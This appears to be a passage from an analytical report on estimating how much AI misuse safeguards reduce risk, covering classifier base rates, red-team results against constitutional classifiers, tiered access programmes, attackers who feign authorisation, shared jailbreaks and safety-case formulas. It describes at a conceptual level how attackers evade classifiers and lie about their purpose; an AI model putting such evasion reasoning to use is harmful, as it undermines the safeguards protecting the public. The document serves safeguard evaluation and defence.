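As with the email filter, the right response depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, and that closing an honest user's account is 1,000 times as bad. Refusing is then worthwhile if the chance of malice exceeds about 0.01%, and closing the account is worthwhile if it exceeds about 9%. The provider should refuse flagged requests and leave the accounts open.

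The false-alarm rate is fairly stable because honest users have no reason to evade the classifier. But attackers who try to evade it can lower the 95% detection rate. The table shows what happens if they reduce that rate to 20%.

| Malicious requests | Share of them flagged | Chance that a flagged request is malicious | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.19% | Refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.04% | Refuse |
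| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 16% | Refuse and close the account |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 3.8% | Refuse |

When attackers are very rare, their adaptation doesn't change the best response, although four in five malicious requests now get through. The higher share of attackers might apply to accounts with earlier violations. A provider that still assumes a 95% detection rate will close some of those accounts when it should have left them open. The choice of response depends mostly on the prior, but an inflated detection rate can still lead to the wrong one.

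Further flags on the same account add evidence, but less than they would if flags were independent. If one account in 100,000 were malicious, a second independent flag would raise the chance of malice from 0.2% to over a quarter. The actual rise is smaller because a legitimate user who triggers one false alarm, such as a toxicologist, will probably trigger another.

Some real responses to suspicious requests suit these odds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cyber requests to a larger classifier. If the two together block a request, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets no more than the older model would give.

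### Where a forecast of attackers belongs

To decide which harms to cover, a provider also has to predict what attackers will do. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It classes ransomware and other malware as prohibited uses, and penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, as high-risk dual use. Fable 5's classifiers block both. They also block many low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

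Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people with the source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This forecast of who sends each kind of request is a sensible basis for the rule, but it is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

The same kind of forecast can guide red teams, the people a developer asks to attack its safeguards. Anthropic proposes to rate each jailbreak by how much capability it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total sets a minimum severity, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw,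 but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

Discoverability is the least stable of these ratings. A technique that took months of specialist work and remains confidential scores zero, but would get the full score once somebody posted it publicly. The rating is useful for deciding what to fix now, but it needs revising whenever attackers learn something new.

People who agree that a jailbreak worked can still disagree about its severity. After the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic argued that attackers had gained nothing unique, because less capable models could find the same software flaws. This argument concerns what attackers can already do and doesn't address whether they could evade the classifier. The think tank CNAS (2026) described the exact severity as contested.

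A developer who claims that a classifier resists attack needs results from people who knew about the classifier and tried to beat it. A forecast that few attackers will try doesn't support the claim, especially since adaptive attacks have broken most of the language-model defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested.

### Classifiers designed against novices

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard Anthropic developed to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output as it is generated and can stop it partway. Both learn from synthetic examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

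One approach to safeguards assumes an attacker who is not an expert, can't check scientific claims himself and needs detailed help with most steps of a long process. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Suppose a jailbreak gives a good answer to 60% of questions, independently of one another. A novice who needs ten good answers and can't recognise a bad one gets a complete set only about 0.6% of the time, whereas an expert who lacks one step gets it 60% of the time. A safeguard that defeats universal jailbreaks may therefore do little against the expert.

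Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The low refusal rate and the 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore come from different systems, and it would be a mistake to quote them together as results for one safeguard.

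Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that evaded this generation of classifiers and built replacements that evaluate each answer together with the question. The production version runs a probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

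| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. If the older system added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the production version would add less than 1%. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which figure for the older system is used. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer designs had lower refusal rates than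 the production version.

There is only weak evidence that the production version is more robust than the two-classifier design before it. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version and found one serious vulnerability. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier design, and attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 48% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of vulnerabilities per attempt is also a poor measure of robustness if attackers share what they find, and the one in the production version took only 30 hours to find.

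Even a refusal by the production version is weak evidence that a user is malicious. That version refuses 50 of every 100,000 requests. If one of the 100,000 is malicious and the classifier catches it, a refused request has only a 2% chance of being the malicious one.

### Different safeguards for different users

Developers' capability thresholds also describe types of attacker. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but still restricts some advanced biology.

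The two thresholds separate attackers by skill and resources but attach no probabilities to them, so they are closer to a list of attacker types the developer must prepare for than to a prior. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many people want to make weapons, which nobody knows. But the developer also can't determine from the thresholds alone how much inconvenience to honest biologists a safeguard justifies.

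Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, so Anthropic has to assume that some users are malicious and will study its classifiers. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and, according to the plans in the system card, in cybersecurity. Only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it, so the main danger is an attacker who gets through the vetting or takes over an approved account.

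OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes its two tiers for approved defenders as of August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often. OpenAI measured how often the model in each tier would carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits.

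| Access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

An attacker who gets into Blue gains little on these tasks, because the model still refuses. Against one who gets into Red, OpenAI relies almost entirely on checks on users, including identity verification, monitoring and legal declarations. In September it also began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts, which makes sense if it expects attackers to steal access as well as apply for it. Leaving defenders in the ordinary tier hinders their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

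GPT-6 Astra, the next model, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), only a small group of testers gets access to the model's advanced cyber abilities at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This amounts to using a different prior for each group of users, although OpenAI doesn't give numbers for these priors.

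OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the 95% in the base-rate example, the 91.5% rate applies only to the attacks tested, and attackers who have studied Astra may succeed more often.

### Attackers who feign a legitimate purpose

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cyber skills differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". If a model asks the user about this, an attacker can lie.

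Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests for working exploits, of which 950 are honest and 50 malicious. At first, 600 of the honest users and 10 of the attackers say they have permission to test the system. A request with this claim then has a 1.6% chance of being malicious, and one without it has a 10% chance, so the provider decides to answer requests that include the claim. Once attackers learn this, all 50 make the claim, and a request that includes it has a 7.7% chance of being malicious, compared with 5% for exploit requests as a whole. The claim has become a slight sign of malice because every attacker now makes it and many honest users don't.

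A claim remains informative if it is much harder for an attacker to fake than for an honest user to prove. If 855 of the honest users could verify their identity and employer and only one attacker could, a verified request would have about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The fraudster's payment link worked the same way. But a criminal group with money and stolen documents may pass a check that stops every amateur, so the attackers who remain may be the most capable.

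This suggests that a provider should give more weight to a user's admission of a harmful purpose than to an unverified claim of a legitimate one. If a user says he wants to break into someone else's network, the provider should become more suspicious, because few people would say so falsely. If he says he has permission, the provider should become only slightly less suspicious unless it can check. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger is apparent from the wider context rather than from an explicit request. That should help against people who reveal their purpose piece by piece, but less against careful attackers, who will reveal less of it.

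Current models don't always treat unsupported claims with enough caution. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Fable 5.1 relies on separate classifiers to compensate for this. These classifiers blocked requests from external testers who stated a harmful objective, which gives real attackers a reason to conceal theirs. In about 74 hours, one group of testers found no universal jailbreak but obtained working exploits in four sessions with the help of a weaker model.

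### Setting access with an explicit attacker model

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) would seem well suited to these choices about access, since attackers can see the rules and differ in how easily they can get around them. A brief literature search found no published language-model safeguard derived from ARA or a Bayesian Stackelberg model, though one may exist. In the basic game of *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender moves first and a single type of attacker responds. The attacker gains 1 from a jailbreak and the defender loses 1, so their interests are fully opposed and a prior over the attacker's goals would add nothing.

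The closest example comes from web security. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) gives each type of attacker a probability, which an expert on the application must supply. The paper calls it a strong assumption that anyone can specify these probabilities accurately.

A made-up example shows how such an attacker model could guide a decision about access. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who want an advanced cyber model without safeguards, 989 are honest, 10 are amateur attackers and one is a professional attacker. On a common scale, serving an honest user does 1 unit of good, while giving access to an amateur does 50 units of harm and giving it to the professional does 400. If the provider checks identities, the amateurs give up, a tenth of the honest users fail the check or don't bother with it, and the professional gets through with a stolen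 identity.

| Policy | Honest users served | Attackers with access | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 989 | 10 amateurs and the professional | 89 |
| Identity check | 890 | The professional | 490 |
| No release | 0 | None | 0 |

The identity check is the best option, even though every attacker knows about it and responds as well as he can. But with three professionals per 1,000 instead of one, the check would produce a net loss of about 310, and the provider should release nothing. The decision depends on the number of professionals, the rarest attackers, which the provider can hardly learn from its own records because those who succeed look like customers.

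The provider could also put the model behind a classifier and release it to everyone. To compare that policy with the others, the provider would need to know how often each type of attacker gets past the classifier after studying it. A prior over attacker types doesn't include those rates, so the provider would have to get them from people who attack the finished system.

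## Attacker models in estimates of how much safeguards reduce risk

A developer can measure how well a safeguard holds up against people who have studied it without knowing how many such people there are. To say how much harm the safeguard prevents, she also has to estimate who will try to get past it, how often, and what they could do with the model's help. The expected harm from misuse in a year is a sum over types of attacker:

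expected harm = sum over τ of n(τ) · b(τ) · h(τ) · D(τ)

Here n(τ) is the number of attempts a year by attackers of type τ, and b(τ) is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguard. h(τ) is the chance that help from a successful attempt leads to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, and D(τ) is the size of that disaster.

All the numbers in the next table are invented, and every disaster is the same size.

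| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of disaster given help | Chance of getting past the safeguard | Expected disasters a year, no safeguard | Expected disasters a year, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1% | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Skilled | 50 | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.0050 | 0.0010 |
| Well-resourced | 2 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.0200 | 0.0180 |
| Total | 1,052 | | | 0.0350 | 0.0191 |

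The safeguard stops 98% of attempts but reduces expected disasters by only 45%, because most of the risk comes from two attempts that will probably succeed.

The developer can't combine the three bypass rates into one figure without weights. A plain average is 37%. Weighting the rates by number of attempts gives 2%, and weighting them by expected disasters gives 55%, the share of the risk that remains. She should also weight by expected disasters when deciding what to improve. Halving the novices' bypass rate would prevent 0.00005 disasters a year, while lowering the well-resourced attackers' rate from 90% to 80% would prevent 0.002, or 40 times as many, though it may be far harder to do.

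These weights depend heavily on how often the rarest attackers try. The same safeguard would reduce expected disasters by 93% if there were no well-resourced attempts, and by 33% if there were four a year. The bypass rates are identical in all three cases, so a developer could make her safeguard look better just by assuming fewer well-resourced attempts.

### When attackers share a bypass

The table leaves out the possibility that somebody finds a way through and posts it. Suppose the bypass rates then rise to 60% for novices, 90% for skilled attackers and 100% for well-resourced ones. Expected disasters rise to 0.0305 a year, so the safeguard now prevents only 13% of them. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance of this happening, and the bypass would work all year, she should expect

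0.7 × 0.0191 + 0.3 × 0.0305 = 0.0225

disasters, a reduction of 36%.

A shared bypass makes attackers succeed or fail together. On average, 18.7% of the novices' attempts get through, or 187 a year, but the actual number is about 10 in most years and about 600 in a year with a shared bypass. The average is enough to calculate the expected number of disasters. But a red team that keeps its findings secret would measure only the 1% success rate without a shared bypass and miss the additional successes when attackers share one.

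The average bypass rate is no longer enough if a posted bypass also attracts more attackers. Suppose it doubles the novices' attempts to 2,000. A developer who multiplies the average number of attempts, 1,300, by the average bypass rate, 18.7%, expects 243 to succeed. The correct average number of successes is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1,200, or 367. Her estimate is a third too low because novices make more attempts in the years when they are most likely to succeed.

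The safeguard's benefit also depends on how long the bypass works. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the safeguard still prevents 43% of that year's expected disasters if the developer closes the bypass after a month, and 29% if closing it takes six months. Both figures are too high if attackers can collect answers for later while the bypass works.

### From red-team hours to attackers' hours

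A fixed bypass rate for each type also conceals how hard the attackers tried. Suppose anyone who attacks this safeguard finds a way through at a steady average rate of once per 1,000 hours. The chance of success after t hours is then

1 − exp(−t / 1,000).

That gives roughly the bypass rates in the table if novices spend 10 hours, skilled attackers 220 and well-resourced ones 2,300. If the developer improves the safeguard so that a bypass takes 2,000 hours on average, the rates fall to 0.5%, 10% and 68%, and the reduction in expected disasters rises from 45% to 59%. But if the well-resourced attackers respond by spending twice as long, their bypass rate returns to 90%.

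With a bypass rate per hour, we can also calculate how little a test proves when it finds no bypasses. If the true rate is one bypass per 1,100 hours, a red team that works for 3,000 hours still has a 6.5% chance of finding none. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so a 3,000-hour test that finds no bypasses can't rule out that rate. At the same rate, an attacker with 2,300 hours has an 88% chance of getting through. The first human test of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers lasted about 3,000 hours.

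*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, recommends five steps for gathering and assessing this kind of evidence. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably along with their assumptions and the attackers they have in mind. They then list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also advises developers to have outsiders gather or check the evidence. None of these steps converts a red-team result into an amount of risk, though. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which the institute published that May, raises the problem of setting thresholds for these results and offers a worked example.

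A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases, which rest on the model being incapable of the harm, from control cases, which rest on measures to prevent it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for a hypothetical developer. It concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

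The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each amount of time.
3. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer adds that time whenever the first team does something that would have got an account banned.
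4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.
5. She uses the result to calculate how much longer a novice's whole project would take, and how many novices would persist that long.

The last step uses this formula:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that a novice who invests time t succeeds. The density f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, so it is a prior over one feature of the attacker. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded assistant. The safeguards then stretch the second curve:

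p_guarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )

where r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. For example, suppose a novice needs 100 answers and makes two requests a day, so the project takes 50 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 70 days, it takes 120. If 40% of novices would keep going for 50 days but only 10% for 120, the safeguards prevent three quarters of the successes that the unguarded assistant would have allowed.

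Clymer and colleagues count an hour of a red-teamer's time as an hour of a novice's. This should overstate the risk from a typical novice, because the developer hires red-teamers for their skill at evading safeguards and pays them large bonuses for success. The red-teamers have at least as much information about the safeguards as novices will, including anything the developer plans to publish, and can buy jailbreaks on the black market. They therefore know as much about the defence as this threat model requires, although the developer needn't give them the white-box access that a test against experts would require. The developer doesn't train the safeguards on the team's attacks, except through the same routine patching that it will use after release.

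The second formula can understate the risk. It assumes that a novice keeps sending requests however long evasion takes, so if evasion takes long enough, it gives him a lower chance of success than he would have with no assistant. A sensible novice would stop using the assistant. The developer can allow for this by using, at each t, the higher of the chances of success with the guarded assistant and without any assistant.

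The basic model also treats attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues deal with shared bypasses in a separate simulation, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, because novices need months to finish a project. A developer who promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time. One month may be realistic, since Anthropic retrained its classifier within three weeks of the Amazon report. But the simulation keeps the number of attempts constant after the jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if an attacker could do great damage within days, and leave such threats as an open problem.

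The restriction to novices is a bigger limitation. In the three-type example, a developer whose safety case covered only novices would report a 99% reduction in risk before any bypass had spread, while skilled and well-resourced attackers accounted for nearly all the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues do require the developer to show separately that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold in any other way. That argument would be reasonable if well-resourced groups gained little from the assistant, but in the example they gain a lot.

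### Estimating what attackers could do

Clymer and colleagues leave the number of attempts and the damage to expert judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, estimate both in more detail in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars if it does.

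They first estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and reports from security companies and governments. They divide each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous ones have. Experts then judge how every factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a range and a level of confidence. Finally, a computer draws many samples from these ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

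When an attack has many steps, a little help with each one can greatly raise the chance of success, and blocking help with only some of them may not lower it much. An attacker with an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, he succeeds 35% of the time. A safeguard that denied him help with only one step would reduce that to 31%.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, discussed them, and then made new ones. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts'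 estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. The number of attackers, the most important input to an estimate of risk reduction, is therefore among the hardest to estimate.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk. Neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and the capabilities they assumed are now a year old.

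Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified model with public weights. Their figures therefore don't measure safeguards. In the risk sum, this assumption sets every bypass rate to 100%, so they needed no red team and had no effort to convert. A developer could use such a model to fill in the table's no-safeguard column, and take the bypass rates from results like those in Clymer and colleagues' procedure.

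The lack of precedents makes all such models hard to check. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives this as the reason that early estimates must rely on experts, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for some reactor risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe another difficulty, which arises when assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, it has only a 60% chance of being true. But the 60% isn't reliable, because the claims usually aren't independent. One misunderstanding about attackers could make several of them false at once.

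### The earlier dispute over terrorism risk

Counter-terrorism analysts argued about a similar calculation fifteen years ago. The US Department of Homeland Security promoted the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended it in 2010. They held that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

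Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to risk assessments. If a terrorist learns which attacks the defender considers most likely, and avoids them because the defender may have prepared for them, that response makes the defender's estimates wrong.

An estimate can also mislead a defender who keeps it secret. In one example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker knows no more than she does, he chooses B, and she should defend only against B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B would work, he chooses B 60% of the time and otherwise tries A.

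| Defence | Expected lives saved if the attacker can't test B | Expected lives saved if he can |
|---|---|---|
| All on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The best defence changes even though the defender's information about A and B is the same. This applies to language models because an attacker can often test a jailbreak on a harmless-looking account before relying on it. The relevant bypass rate is then that of the best method he can find, not that of the average method.

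Their other main example supports dividing attackers into types. The data are invented.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, but it has a lower overall success rate because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would therefore strengthen her defences against A. If that pushes attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A developer could similarly underrate a jailbreak that has a low success rate in her logs because mostly novices have tried it.

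Ezell and Collins objected in a letter to the journal, and *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes several of their points. Ezell and Collins wrote that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider facts that only the terrorists know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They added that the formula omits correlations among its three terms, which can reverse its ranking of risks.

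Ezell and Collins also defended expert forecasts by citing a US military system's target of 80% accuracy and 70% precision in predicting crises. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system which found that a crude model could nearly reach the target by predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict. Similarly, a forecast that no jailbreak will spread next month may be right in most months and still be useless for deciding how to prepare.

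Brown and Cox are right to criticise estimates that treat the attacker's choice as a fixed probability. But they solve their two-attack example with an expected-value calculation whose probabilities depend on what the attacker can learn, and they say such modelling is possible and worth doing. Their examples therefore count against forecasts that ignore the attacker's response, not against those that adversarial risk analysis produces. Where the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend the same worst-case rule that a cautious defender with a set of priors would use. Ezell and Collins have a point about scale, since both examples are much smaller than a real problem.

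### Reporting an estimate

Readers can't tell from a single percentage how much of an estimate depends on the prior and how much on the safeguard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass a safeguard, how well the model performs after a bypass, and how developers reassess the safeguard after new findings. It recommends reporting this for each major way of offering the model, since the safeguards may differ. GovAI also outlines how evaluators might judge whether safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

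A developer estimating risk reduction should at least report the result under her prior, for the worst plausible type of attacker, and after a shared bypass. In the three-type example, the report would look like this.

| Case | Expected disasters, no safeguard | Expected disasters, with safeguard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, with a 30% chance of a shared bypass | 0.0350 | 0.0225 | 36% |
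| Well-resourced attackers only, no shared bypass | 0.0200 | 0.0180 | 10% |
| All attackers, after a shared bypass | 0.0350 | 0.0305 | 13% |

She should publish the numbers of attempts beside it, so that a reader who expects four well-resourced attempts a year can redo the calculation. If the second or third row is unacceptable, she has a reason to restrict access even though the first row looks tolerable.

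The developer should also decide in advance how incidents will change the estimate, because afterwards she will be tempted to explain them away. Suppose she gives her 30% the weight of ten years of evidence, as if she had seen a shared bypass in three of those years. If one occurs in the next year, the figure rises to 4 in 11, or 36%, and the estimated reduction in risk falls from 36% to 34%. If she treats her 30% as a guess worth only two years of evidence, the same bypass raises it to 53%, and the reduction falls to 28%. The second rule seems more justified for a new kind of safeguard, since nobody has ten years of experience with one.

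She should update on bypasses and near misses rather than wait for disasters, because a year without a disaster is almost no evidence that the safeguard works. In the example, the chance of such a year is about 98% with the safeguard and 97% without it.
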